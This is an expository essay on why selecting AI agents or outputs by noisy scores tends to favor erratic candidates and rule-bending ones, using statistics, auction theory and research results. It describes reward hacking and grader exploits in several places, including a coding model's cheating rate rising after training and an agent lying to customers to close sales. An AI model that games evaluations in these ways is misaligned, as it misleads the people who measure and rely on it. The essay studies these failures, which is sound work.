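# Selecting on noisy outcomes favors high-variance and rule-bending AI agents

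## Choosing the top scorer when scores are noisy

People who build or buy AI systems often choose between versions by measuring each one and keeping the one that scores best. A *candidate* is anything chosen this way, such as a model output, a saved copy of a model, an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools), a program, or, outside AI, an investment fund or a trader. The *score* is the measured result that decides the choice. Chance affects nearly every score, so the top-scoring candidate has usually been lucky as well as good.

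When scores are partly luck, choosing the highest one may favor agents with erratic results and agents that score well by breaking the rules of the test. This effect on the kind of candidate that wins is less well understood than the effect on the winner's score, which statisticians worked out long ago.

### Four everyday selections

The quickest form of selection, *best-of-n*, takes seconds. A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so a developer can draw n answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. Sometimes the score comes from a full check, such as running the program the model wrote. But full checks and human graders are expensive, so developers often replace them with a *reward model*, a second model trained to score outputs.

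Developers also choose among versions of a model saved during training, called *checkpoints*, and usually keep only one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took 75 finished training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it again on the other. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the questions used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the fresh questions.

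Small tests make this worse. The engineer Luv Verma at first compared checkpoints of a search agent on about 36 questions per subject. As Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, tells it, the best one answered 66.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and 55.6% once the set had 500 questions. (Verma's 500-question results do not all agree with one another, so the exact size of the drop is shaky.)

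On a public leaderboard, the candidates are whole models or agents, and customers, researchers and funders select among them by looking at the top row. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real software problems. It listed 173 entries, with two tied for the lead at 79.2%. They estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of the leading score. That is more than the typical gain when a new record was set in 2025, when the top score rose 13 times by a median of 0.8 points.

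Investors have long made the same choice by buying last year's best fund. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that, of the US funds that buy shares in large companies and started in the top half of their group, 4.5% stayed there for five years. If chance alone had decided the rankings each year, 6.25% would have stayed, so S&P attributes outperformance to luck more than skill. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that only 0.46% of the US stock funds in the top quarter in 2021 remained there through 2025, but this is slightly more than the 0.39% expected by chance.

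### What a score is made of

All four cases fit one equation:

score = true quality + error

*True quality* is the average result a candidate would get over unlimited fair trials of whatever the selector cares about. Nobody observes it directly. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this form to study *agent evolution*, a loop that proposes changes to an agent's prompts, skills or code and keeps those that score higher.

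Assume for now that the error is pure chance and averages zero. This is *evaluation noise*, and it varies each time the same candidate is tested. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits it by source. Some of it arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries, and averaging over repeated tries reduces that part. The rest comes from which questions are on the test, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce it. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, a new draw of 100 questions would typically change either total by about 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

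Scores also vary noticeably between repeated runs of the same agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each with identical settings. Across twelve setups, an agent's best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than its worst. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

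*Outcome variance* is how widely a candidate's real results spread because of how the candidate behaves. It is easy to confuse with evaluation noise, which is error in the score. If a trader borrows money to double every bet, the monthly results swing twice as far. An investor who judges the trader on a single month gets all of that swing as noise in the score. Averaging 100 similar, independent months cuts the noise to a tenth and gives a better estimate of the trader's average, but next month's result is just as uncertain as before.

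An agent's performance can also vary between attempts at the same problem. One coding agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved an average of 34.4% of the problems in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. More careful measurement would not remove this variation for someone who deploys the agent. A single good score can hide it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that two agents had the same best single-run score of 0.80 on an expense-claim task, but describes one of those scores as not reproducible.

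### The winner's curse

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the top score will exceed that candidate's true quality by 1.54 standard deviations of the error, even though each of the ten scores is an unbiased measurement.

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the selected candidate's score to overstate its true quality. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) brought the idea to decision analysis, where an adviser estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. Even a careful adviser with no rival bidders will encounter the problem.

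The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but each added candidate increases it by less. The last column below shows the overstatement for a test whose error has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the error | In points, if the error is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
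| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

A developer who draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score should expect that score to overstate the output's quality considerably. Drawing ten times as many outputs increases the overstatement by less than a factor of ten.

The direction of the effect does not depend on the bell curve or on the candidates being equal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose T is the top scorer and B is the truly best candidate (they may be the same). The overstatement is T's score minus T's quality. Because B's quality is at least as high as T's, the overstatement is at least T's score minus B's quality. Because T's score is at least as high as B's, the overstatement is also at least B's score minus B's quality. That difference is the error in B's score, which averages zero, so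 the average overstatement cannot be negative.

The size of the overstatement depends on the candidates. It is close to its largest when they are equally good, because luck alone then decides their order. Smith and Winkler also tried three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart. Their original figures for unequal options contained a simulation mistake, and their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the overstatement in this case from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The selector picks the truly best option 73% of the time. When the options are three standard deviations apart, the overstatement falls to 0.07 and the right choice is almost certain. The overstatement is also smaller when candidates share errors. If a test happens to be easy, for example, every score rises together and the ranking stays the same.

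Choosing the top scorer can still be the right decision when scores are noisy. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) places the error in the estimate, and notes that the decision can be perfectly sensible even when the forecast attached to it is too optimistic. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the top scorer is still the best bet, though it won't be as good as it looked.

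The winning score can greatly overstate accuracy when a loop selects repeatedly on the same few questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

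### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is to believe an extreme score less, and to believe it less still when the test was noisy. *Shrinkage* pulls each score toward the average of the group:

estimate = m + r × (score − m)

Here m is the group mean, and r measures how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences:

r = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

Variance is the standard deviation squared. With a perfect test, r is 1 and each candidate's estimated ability equals its score. As noise makes up more of the score, r falls toward 0 and every candidate's estimate moves toward the group average.

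Suppose the group mean is 50 and true quality has a standard deviation of 10. Candidate A scores 80 on a noisy test whose error has a standard deviation of 20. Candidate B scores 70 on a more precise test whose error has a standard deviation of 5.

- For A, r = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, so the estimate is 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56.
- For B, r = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so the estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66.

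B is the better choice because its estimated quality is 10 points above A's, even though A scored 10 points higher. A would have needed a score of 130 on the rough test to match B's estimate of 66. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, there is still about a 16% chance that A is the better candidate.

Shrinkage reversed the order only because the two tests differed in noise. If both errors had been 20, both scores would have shrunk by the same factor and A would have stayed ahead. When some candidates' scores are noisier than others', picking the highest raw score can mean choosing the wrong candidate, not only overestimating the chosen one.

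Smith and Winkler propose ranking by estimates of this kind, which removes the curse entirely if the inputs are right. Ben-Haim asks where those inputs come from. Someone choosing among four checkpoints has hardly any data on how much checkpoints differ in true quality, and a wrong guess about that makes r wrong too.

Shrinkage is better established as a way to correct the forecast than as a way to get a better agent. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor from the loops' own records. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage over the other rewrites was off by 5.0 points on average before shrinkage and by 0.6 after it. But the factor estimated from any one run was imprecise, and over whole runs, none of the more careful acceptance rules they tested, including one based on this kind of shrinkage, did better than keeping the top scorer.

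### When the error is not chance

The errors discussed so far average zero, but those caused by evaluation shortcuts do not. An *evaluation shortcut* is a way to raise the score without doing the intended task better. Suppose an automatic grader gives credit only for answers in one format. Adding a sentence about that format to an agent's prompt would sharply raise its score, even though the agent would solve no more problems than before.

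Zeng and colleagues found such shortcuts behind many of the largest gains reported for agent evolution. They picked the rule in each evolved prompt that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that rule to the original agent. This recovered a median of 90% of the improvement. When they fixed the evaluations that had allowed a shortcut and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

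*Rule-bending* is the broader term, and covers raising a score through evaluation shortcuts, deception or breaking the stated rules. Learning which format a grader scores highest is among the mildest forms. An agent that lies to a customer to close a sale is also bending the rules if its owner measures it by closed sales.

The equation now needs another term:

score = true quality + gain from rule-bending + evaluation noise

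Running the same test again changes the noise but not the gain from rule-bending, and a larger test of the same kind would only confirm that gain. Zeng and colleagues define true quality as the average score over repeated evaluations, so the format trick counts as quality under their definition. It is excluded only if true quality means what the selector actually cares about, as it does above. Shrinkage doesn't remove the gain either, because it corrects only for chance.

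Selection on noisy outcomes could favor variance, so that the winners are more erratic or take bigger risks than the candidates they beat. It could also favor rule-bending, so that the winners owe more of their score to shortcuts, deception or broken rules. Neither effect follows from the winner's curse alone. If ten candidates are equally good, steady and honest, the winner will be overrated but just as steady and honest as the other nine. Selection can favor variance or rule-bending only if the candidates already differ in these respects and the score rewards the difference.

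## Theory: why the top scorer is often the most variable candidate

### Steady and volatile agents

Suppose a company has to choose among two kinds of agents, steady and volatile, and sees only their scores. Steady agents' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Volatile agents' scores have a lower mean, −0.5, but a larger standard deviation, 2. An agent's true quality is the mean of its scores.

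If the company tests one agent of each kind, the steady one scores higher about 59% of the time. That advantage disappears with two of each, and with 50 of each, a steady agent rarely gets the top score.

| Agents of each kind | Chance that a volatile agent has the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 50 | 97% |

Only an extreme score wins in a large field, and most extreme scores come from volatile agents. About 6.7% of volatile agents score above 2.5, compared with 0.6% of steady agents, so volatile agents are about 11 times as common in that range. Above 3.5, they are nearly 100 times as common.

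The company therefore ends up with an agent of quality −0.5 instead of one of quality 0, and testing more agents makes this mistake more likely. If the company knew which agents were volatile, it could choose a steady one.

The share of agents the company keeps also matters. In this example, 31% of each kind score above 0.5. Volatile agents are overrepresented among those kept if the company keeps less than 31% of all agents, and steady agents are overrepresented if it keeps more.

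The same agents win whether the extra spread is evaluation noise, for example from a shorter test, or outcome variance. The company loses half a point of quality in both cases, but if the agents' work itself is erratic, the company's results also keep fluctuating.

### When a higher score is a worse sign

In this example, agents with very high scores have lower average true quality than agents with moderate scores. With equal numbers of both kinds, about 38% of the agents that score close to 1 are volatile, so the average true quality at that score is −0.19. At a score of 3.5, 97% are volatile and the average is −0.48.

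Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu explored this possibility with two models in their 2012 paper *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes both. In the first model, people of differing skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. When this reinforcement is strong, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. In the second, random noise raises or lowers each person's performance, and the results are similar when the noise is large.

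Each result requires a particular kind of luck. The reinforcement model in Denrell and Liu's *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* (2021) assumes that the strength of reinforcement differs between settings and that the evaluator doesn't know how strong it is. An extreme success then suggests that reinforcement was strong, and so is weak evidence of skill. The noise result requires errors with fat tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. If quality and errors both follow bell curves and the errors have the same spread for everyone, a higher score always means higher expected quality, as in the shrinkage formula.

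If the evaluator knows that reinforcement is strong, the misleading scores can be in the middle instead of at the top. Denrell and Liu model products that buyers choose partly because other buyers did. A poor product with a lucky start can reach a medium market share, ahead of good products without one, but good products still get the largest shares. They found this pattern in action and adventure films, whose average ratings rise with sales, then fall, then rise again.

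Earnings data give some support to the 2012 theory. Oikofuge reports on a 2023 study by Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol that compared Swedish men's scores on a military cognitive test with their later pay. Average scores rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then leveled off and dipped slightly at the very top. The theory predicts this pattern, but family wealth or connections could produce the same plateau, and a cognitive test measures only part of what makes someone good at a job.

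### Luck that lasts

Under repeated selection, a candidate who survives by luck has to keep being lucky, so whether selection removes such candidates depends on how long luck lasts. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this with a simulation of 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Skill was either 1 or 0, with equal probability. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

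When firms drew new luck each period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, however extreme the luck could be. When each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it for life, the result depended on the distribution. The skilled share still rose if luck was normally distributed. But if luck came from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which occasionally produces enormous values, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%, where it had started. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

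This happens because the bar for survival keeps rising, while skill always adds just one point. The table shows what share of the firms above a given bar are skilled, if half of all firms are skilled.

| Performance bar | Bell-curve luck | Luck with a very long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

To clear a bar of 10, an unskilled firm needs luck above 10 and a skilled firm needs luck above 9. Under a bell curve, luck above 10 is thousands of times rarer than luck above 9. With the long tail, it is only slightly rarer, so clearing the bar is almost no evidence of skill.

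A distribution is *long-tailed* if, for any fixed y, the chance of exceeding c + y divided by the chance of exceeding c approaches 1 as c grows. Denrell and colleagues prove that when luck is permanent, the skilled share among survivors returns to its starting level if and only if luck is long-tailed. The log-normal and Pareto distributions are long-tailed, while the normal and logistic are not. In further simulations without permanent luck, where performance drifted as each period's luck added to the last, the skilled share still fell eventually if enough firms left in each period.

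In this model, surviving longer can be weaker evidence of skill. That matters mainly to someone who wants to learn from the survivors, because average performance still rises throughout. The model doesn't show selection favoring variance, since all its firms are equally volatile. Evaluation noise can become permanent in a similar way when a leaderboard or selection loop keeps an old score instead of testing the candidate again.

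Selectors may even have good reason to let early luck influence later results. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) models an organization that compares two workers twice, sees only who did better each time, and wants to pick the abler one. The organization's best policy is to give the first winner a head start in the second comparison, even when noise almost entirely decides the first.

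### Discounting noisy scores

Shrinkage corrects for unequal noise, but it requires knowing how true quality varies among the candidates. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a selector can do without that knowledge. In its model, each of n boxes contains a hidden, nonnegative reward drawn from the same unknown distribution. The selector sees an estimate of each reward with a bell-curve error, knows the standard deviation of each box's error, and may open one box.

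When all the errors are equally large, the top estimate is still the best bet, provided that they follow a bell curve. (Suppose instead that rewards are −1 or +1 and errors are −10 or +10. An estimate of 9 can then only come from a reward of −1, and an estimate of −9 only from a reward of +1.)

Taking the top estimate can fail badly when errors are unequal. Suppose most boxes' estimates have no error, but a few have enormous errors. The top estimate almost certainly comes from one of those few, and since their estimates are nearly all error, choosing it is little better than picking one of the noisy boxes at random. A selector who ignored the noisy boxes would get close to the best reward. When a few boxes hold most of the value, the best reward can be about n times the average, so the loss from following the top estimate has no upper limit as n grows.

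Bax and colleagues earlier suggested penalizing each estimate by subtracting c times the standard deviation of its error. This beats using the raw estimate for some small positive c. But a small penalty still leaves the boxes with the noisiest estimates ranked highest, while a large one pushes down good boxes with only modest errors. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues construct a set of boxes with both problems, so every value of c fails. Even when rewards follow the well-behaved exponential distribution, the best such rule can fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

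The proposed rule drops the noisiest boxes instead of penalizing them. The selector picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the boxes, starting with the least noisy, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The cutoff is random because how much noise is too much depends on the unknown rewards, so no fixed cutoff is safe. The selector only needs to know how the boxes rank by noise.

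If a fraction c of the boxes have small enough errors, the rule is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least c²/20 of what a prophet who sees every hidden reward would earn. "Small enough" means no more than the expected best reward among that many boxes, divided by 5√(2 ln n). With 100 boxes, the limit is about a fifteenth of the expected best reward.

If half the boxes qualify, the guarantee is only 1/80 of the prophet's reward. This worst-case guarantee is useful because it doesn't shrink as the number of boxes grows. For rewards whose tails are no heavier than the exponential distribution's, a variant of the rule needs far fewer quiet boxes. With 10,000 boxes, 100 quiet ones would be enough, but the guarantee falls to 1/2,304 of the prophet's reward. If nearly all the boxes are very noisy, no rule does much better than choosing at random.

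A company could apply the idea by leaving out the agents it has tested least. If it knows how many questions each agent answered, it can rank the agents by evaluation noise. But it can't tell from one score per agent which agents are erratic, so the rule protects less against outcome variance.

### Contestants who choose their own risk

So far, volatility has been a fixed trait. A contestant who gains only by coming first may also choose it.

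*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) models contestants who are either strong or weak and who can play safe or gamble. If everyone plays safe, a strong contestant always beats a weak one. A gamble gives either the best possible result, which beats any safe one, or the worst, and strong contestants' gambles succeed more often. Contestants know their own strength but not their rivals', and ties are broken at random.

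Suppose half of all contestants are strong, and gambles succeed 20% of the time for weak contestants and 30% for strong ones. With two contestants, a weak one who plays safe wins only if the other is also weak and loses the tie-break. That gives a 25% chance of winning, which is better than the 20% chance that a gamble succeeds. So everyone plays safe, and a strong contestant wins whenever at least one of the two is strong, which is 75% of the time.

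With three contestants, if everyone plays safe, a weak one wins only if both rivals are also weak and it wins the three-way tie. The chance of that is only about 8%, so weak contestants gamble while strong ones still play safe. The chance that at least one contestant is strong rises to 87.5%, but the chance that a strong one wins falls to 66.5%.

Improving the pool of contestants can backfire in the same way. With two contestants and the same odds, raising the share of strong contestants in the pool from 58% to 62% makes the weak ones gamble, which lowers the chance that a strong contestant wins from 82% to 76%.

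Hvide and Kristiansen prove that more or better contestants can make selection worse, but whether they do depends on the model's parameter values. They limited the available gambles because, with bell-curve results and no cost or limit on risk, weak contestants would keep raising their variance and the contest would turn into a lottery.

In *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018), contestants can gamble by choosing any distribution of non-negative scores whose average equals their ability. Suppose there is one prize and each contestant is equally likely, independently of the others, to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 1). If contestants simply scored their ability, the winner would be strong 75% of the time with two contestants and 99.9% of the time with ten. When they can gamble, the winner is strong two-thirds of the time, whether there are two contestants or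 a thousand.

This happens because contestants spread out their gambles until an extra point of score adds the same chance of winning anywhere in the range. If it added more in one place, someone could gain by gambling differently. The chance of winning is then proportional to average score, so a strong contestant, with twice the average of a weak one, is exactly twice as likely to win. Adding contestants only makes the gambles bigger. In this example, the highest scores anyone aims for rise from 3 with two contestants to 15 with ten.

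Once competition is this intense, the selector loses nothing by limiting the number of contestants. If the extra contestants are less likely to be strong than the original ones, keeping them out improves the winner's expected ability. Fang and Noe also consider a university that approves more applicants than it has places for and then draws lots among them. With enough applicants, this reduces risk-taking without lowering the quality of those admitted. In a 2021 revision, *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, they find that a firm may get better at selecting for ability by promoting some people who probably don't deserve it, because a more generous standard gives everyone less reason to take risks.

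All of this assumes that contestants know the rules and adjust to them. If a model has no information that its answer will compete with 99 others, the competition gives it no reason to take more risks. But selection can still favor high-variance candidates even if none of them chooses to take risks.

### What the winner passes on

When the company from the first example retests its winner, a volatile agent that scored 4 will average −0.5, because its winning score depended on luck. Its standard deviation will still be 2. Copies of the agent will have the same average and standard deviation, so they won't reliably repeat the winning score.

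Suppose the company starts with a large number of agents, half of each kind. It keeps the top-scoring 10%, fills the next round with copies of them, and tests them all again. The share of volatile agents rises to 73% after one round, just over 90% after two, and 98% after three. The agents' average quality falls from −0.25 to −0.49, even though the company kept the highest scorers every time.

Inheritance can also cause problems when every candidate is equally exposed to luck. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which offspring inherit their parent's genetic fitness, altered by random mutation. Each individual's result is its fitness plus luck, and offspring don't inherit the luck. The individuals with the best results become the parents of the next generation.

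In simulations with 100,000 individuals, allowing fewer of them to reproduce made average fitness rise faster up to a point, beyond which stricter selection slowed the improvement. With so few places, chance mostly decided who reproduced, and the fittest lines kept dying out. This effect is called "selection of the luckiest". It is consistent with the finding of Denrell and colleagues that skill keeps rising when luck is new each time, because fitness still rises here, only more slowly than under milder selection. But since everyone's luck varies by the same amount, this model can't show selection favoring risk-taking.

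*Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017) simulates populations in which offspring inherit a risk preference. Cautious individuals always receive a payoff of 10, while risk-takers receive 5 or 15 with equal chances, so both average 10. Each population starts half cautious and half risk-taking. If only the top 10% reproduce, nearly all the parents are risk-takers, because about a quarter of the population has received 15, more than any cautious individual can get. Hvide and Kristiansen cite a similar result by Dekel and Scotchmer, who found that evolution favors a love of risk when a contest decides who breeds and children inherit their parents' attitude to risk.

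The shape of the payoff distribution matters as well as its variance. Suppose risk-takers receive 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, which keeps the same average and variance, and the top 20% reproduce. If risk-takers make up half the population, only 5% of the population receives 25. Cautious individuals fill the remaining places because their payoff of 10 is higher than 8.33, and the risk-takers' share drops to about 25% in one generation. In nearly all of Kolodny and Stern's simulations with these payoffs, cautious individuals completely replaced risk-takers.

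The opposite shape, a small chance of a very large loss (*tail risk*), is more worrying. Suppose risk-takers receive 12.5 four times in five and nothing the fifth time, again with the same average and variance. If the top half reproduce, the risk-takers' share jumps from 50% to about 80% in one generation, because it doesn't matter how far below the cutoff the losers fall. Kolodny and Stern found that risk-taking won in almost every run when the top half reproduced and risk-takers were more likely to get the high payoff than the low one.

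These effects weaken as each result depends on more decisions, because a risk-taker's good and bad payoffs then average out. Judging agents on many independent tasks has the same benefit, provided the rare large loss shows up in those tasks.

### Rules that favor steady candidates

A rule that removes the worst performers usually favors cautious candidates, because volatile ones are overrepresented at the bottom as well as the top. If the company in the first example discarded only the lowest-scoring 10% of a large group, about 94% of those discarded would be volatile, and the volatile share would fall from 50% to 45%. In Kolodny and Stern's simulations with payoffs of 5, 10 and 15, the cautious strategy won whenever more than half of the population reproduced.

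Denrell and colleagues cite work by Levinthal and Posen in which selection eliminates firms that are still learning. Experimenting makes these firms' short-run results vary, and the firms may fail before they see the long-run benefits.

Selection in proportion to payoff also slightly favors caution. Suppose a cautious individual always gets a payoff of 10, while a risk-taker is equally likely to get 5 or 15. The risk-taker's expected share of the offspring is 5/15, or 33%, if it gets 5, and 15/25, or 60%, if it gets 15. These average to about 47%, which is less than half even though both individuals have the same average payoff. The risk-taker falls short because a good result for it also raises the total payoff by which its share is divided.

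In Kolodny and Stern's simulations of this rule, cautious individuals took over the population in 53% to 56% of runs, and their advantage was undetectable once each individual made ten decisions in its lifetime. Risk-takers won all 10,000 runs with a population of 1,000 when the number of offspring was instead proportional to payoff raised to the power 1.26, which gives a little extra weight to the best results.

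Training a model to raise its average reward is risk-neutral. A policy that always earns 10 has the same average reward as one that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability, and unbiased training updates favor neither in expectation. But if the reward is a prize for coming first, raising the average reward means raising the chance of winning, which again creates an incentive to take risks.

Some learning methods come to choose safer options without being designed to. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) studies a common method called ε-greedy. At each step, it usually takes the action with the best average payoff so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Suppose one lever always pays 0 and another pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have the same average payoff, yet the probability that the method pulls the safe lever approaches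 1 over time.

The cause is uneven re-testing. After a lucky streak on the risky lever, the method keeps pulling it, and the new payoffs bring the inflated average back down. After an unlucky streak, it mostly stops pulling the lever, so the average stays too low for a long time. One-off selection has the opposite bias because nobody re-tests a lucky score.

The proof assumes that ε shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that the method never stops exploring. It also assumes that the safe action's payoff is fixed and that the risky payoffs are symmetric. When Haupt and Narayanan relaxed the last two assumptions in simulations, the preference for low variance weakened but did not disappear. For a while, this preference can even outweigh a higher average payoff from the risky action.

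The paper offers two corrections, either of which removes the preference for the safe action under the conditions of its proofs. One gives more weight to payoffs from actions the method was unlikely to choose at the time. The other adds a bonus to the estimate for any action the method has rarely tried, so that it tries the action again and further results can show whether an early bad one was just bad luck.

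## Theory: why the same selection finds rule-breaking

A high-variance candidate needs luck to come first, but a candidate that bends the rules may not need it, because the shortcut itself raises its score. Picking the top scorer can favor rule-bending candidates in three ways. A large batch of outputs may contain a rare exploit, which is an output that scores well through a shortcut. A shortcut may also add more points than the noise can hide. Finally, the score may not measure the harm the shortcut causes.

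### Rare exploits in large batches

Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs exploit the grader, and every exploit outscores all honest work. If a developer draws n independent outputs, the winner is honest only if all n are honest. The chance that the winner is an exploit is therefore

1 − 0.995^n

If each output has a 0.5% chance of containing an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit is 5% in 10 outputs, 39% in 100 and 92% in 500. A developer who first read 20 outputs by hand would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit.

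*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an imaginary model with only five possible outputs. The best output has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.80, and the model produces it 16% of the time. Two bad outputs score higher. One has a quality of 0.4, scores 0.92 and appears 3.5% of the time. The other has a quality of 0.1, gets a perfect score of 1.00 and appears 0.5% of the time. The table shows what happens as the developer draws more outputs.

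| Outputs drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Chance that the 0.5% exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 92% |

Drawing eight outputs more than doubles the quality, but drawing 100 gives a slightly worse result than drawing one. The score keeps rising as more outputs are drawn, so a developer who sees only scores can't tell when to stop.

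The 92% figure assumes that the 0.5% rate applies to every problem. If the model instead exploits the grader half the time on one problem in a hundred and never on the others, the average rate is still 0.5%, but the winner among 500 draws would be an exploit on only about 1% of problems.

The effect of selection also depends on whether exploits score higher than honest work or only tie with it. Many coding tests record only a pass or a fail, so an exploit that passes ties with every honest solution that passes. If half of all outputs pass honestly and 0.5% pass by an exploit, a random pick among the passing outputs is an exploit about 1% of the time, however many outputs the developer draws. On a hard problem where only 0.5% pass honestly, half of the passing outputs are exploits.

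### Selecting outputs, training weights and rewriting prompts

Best-of-n can only return outputs the model already sometimes produces, because every candidate comes from the unchanged model. The chance of seeing a particular output in n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each output, a batch of 100 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it.

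Training changes a model's chance of cheating on each output. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had a cheating rate of 4% before training and 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If cheating were independent between outputs, a batch of 13 from the original model would also have about a 41% chance of containing at least one cheat, but the model's chance of cheating on its next output would still be 4%.

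A rewritten prompt also carries over to later tasks. People can read it but may not foresee its effects. Wahi describes a prompt change in a working system that raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary the grader favored, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

None of the three methods is always the safest. Wahi also tried a grader that gives 0.90 to the imaginary model's most common output, even though that output is worthless. With this grader, drawing just two outputs lowers the average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. A restricted adjustment that stands in for prompt rewriting lowers it to 0.04, although the same kind of adjustment had kept quality fairly high, at 0.60, under the first grader.

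Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared such methods on 72 simulated systems of rules, giving each method the same number of attempts. In 32 systems based on real regulations, reinforcement learning turned up 61% of the loopholes that regulators had later closed, and a single large batch of outputs turned up 54%. In 20 systems set in invented worlds, the large batch did better, by 61% to 52%. (These figures count every loophole a method found, whether or not it produced the top score.)

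The effects of these methods can also compound. If a new prompt raises the exploit rate from 0.5% to 5%, the chance that an exploit wins a batch of ten rises from 5% to 40%. Training on the winners could then make the exploit persist.

### Shortcuts that stand out from the noise

Honest improvements to an agent are often small and help with only a few tasks. A shortcut can raise the score on most tasks at once, because the same grader marks them all. Zeng and colleagues define the *resolution* of an evaluation as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They argue that agent evolution keeps shortcuts because their gains exceed the resolution, but loses smaller real improvements.

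Evaluation noise on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, had a measured standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. Suppose a developer tests ten agents with that much noise, and one is truly 2 points better than the other nine, which are equal. The better agent gets the top score about 19% of the time, compared with 10% if the developer chose at random. If its advantage is instead a shortcut worth 20 points, it comes first more than 99% of the time. Ten agents are enough in this example because one already has the shortcut, but a rare exploit may take hundreds of draws to appear.

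Requiring a bigger lead protects against luck but makes this problem worse. Suppose the developer tests a changed agent against the current one, with the same noise, and accepts the change only if it scores at least 10 points higher. A useless change passes 6% of the time and a real 2-point improvement 10% of the time, but a shortcut that adds 20 points passes 94% of the time. A more precise test would let the developer lower the threshold and keep more of the real improvements, but the shortcut would still pass.

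The argument assumes that some shortcuts produce large gains and that honest changes rarely do. An honest change worth 20 points would stand out just as clearly as a shortcut worth 20 points.

### Costs that fall outside the score

Some strategies look good because the selector stops counting too early. Suppose a strategy earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 200 with probability 1%. On average it loses about 1 per round:

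0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

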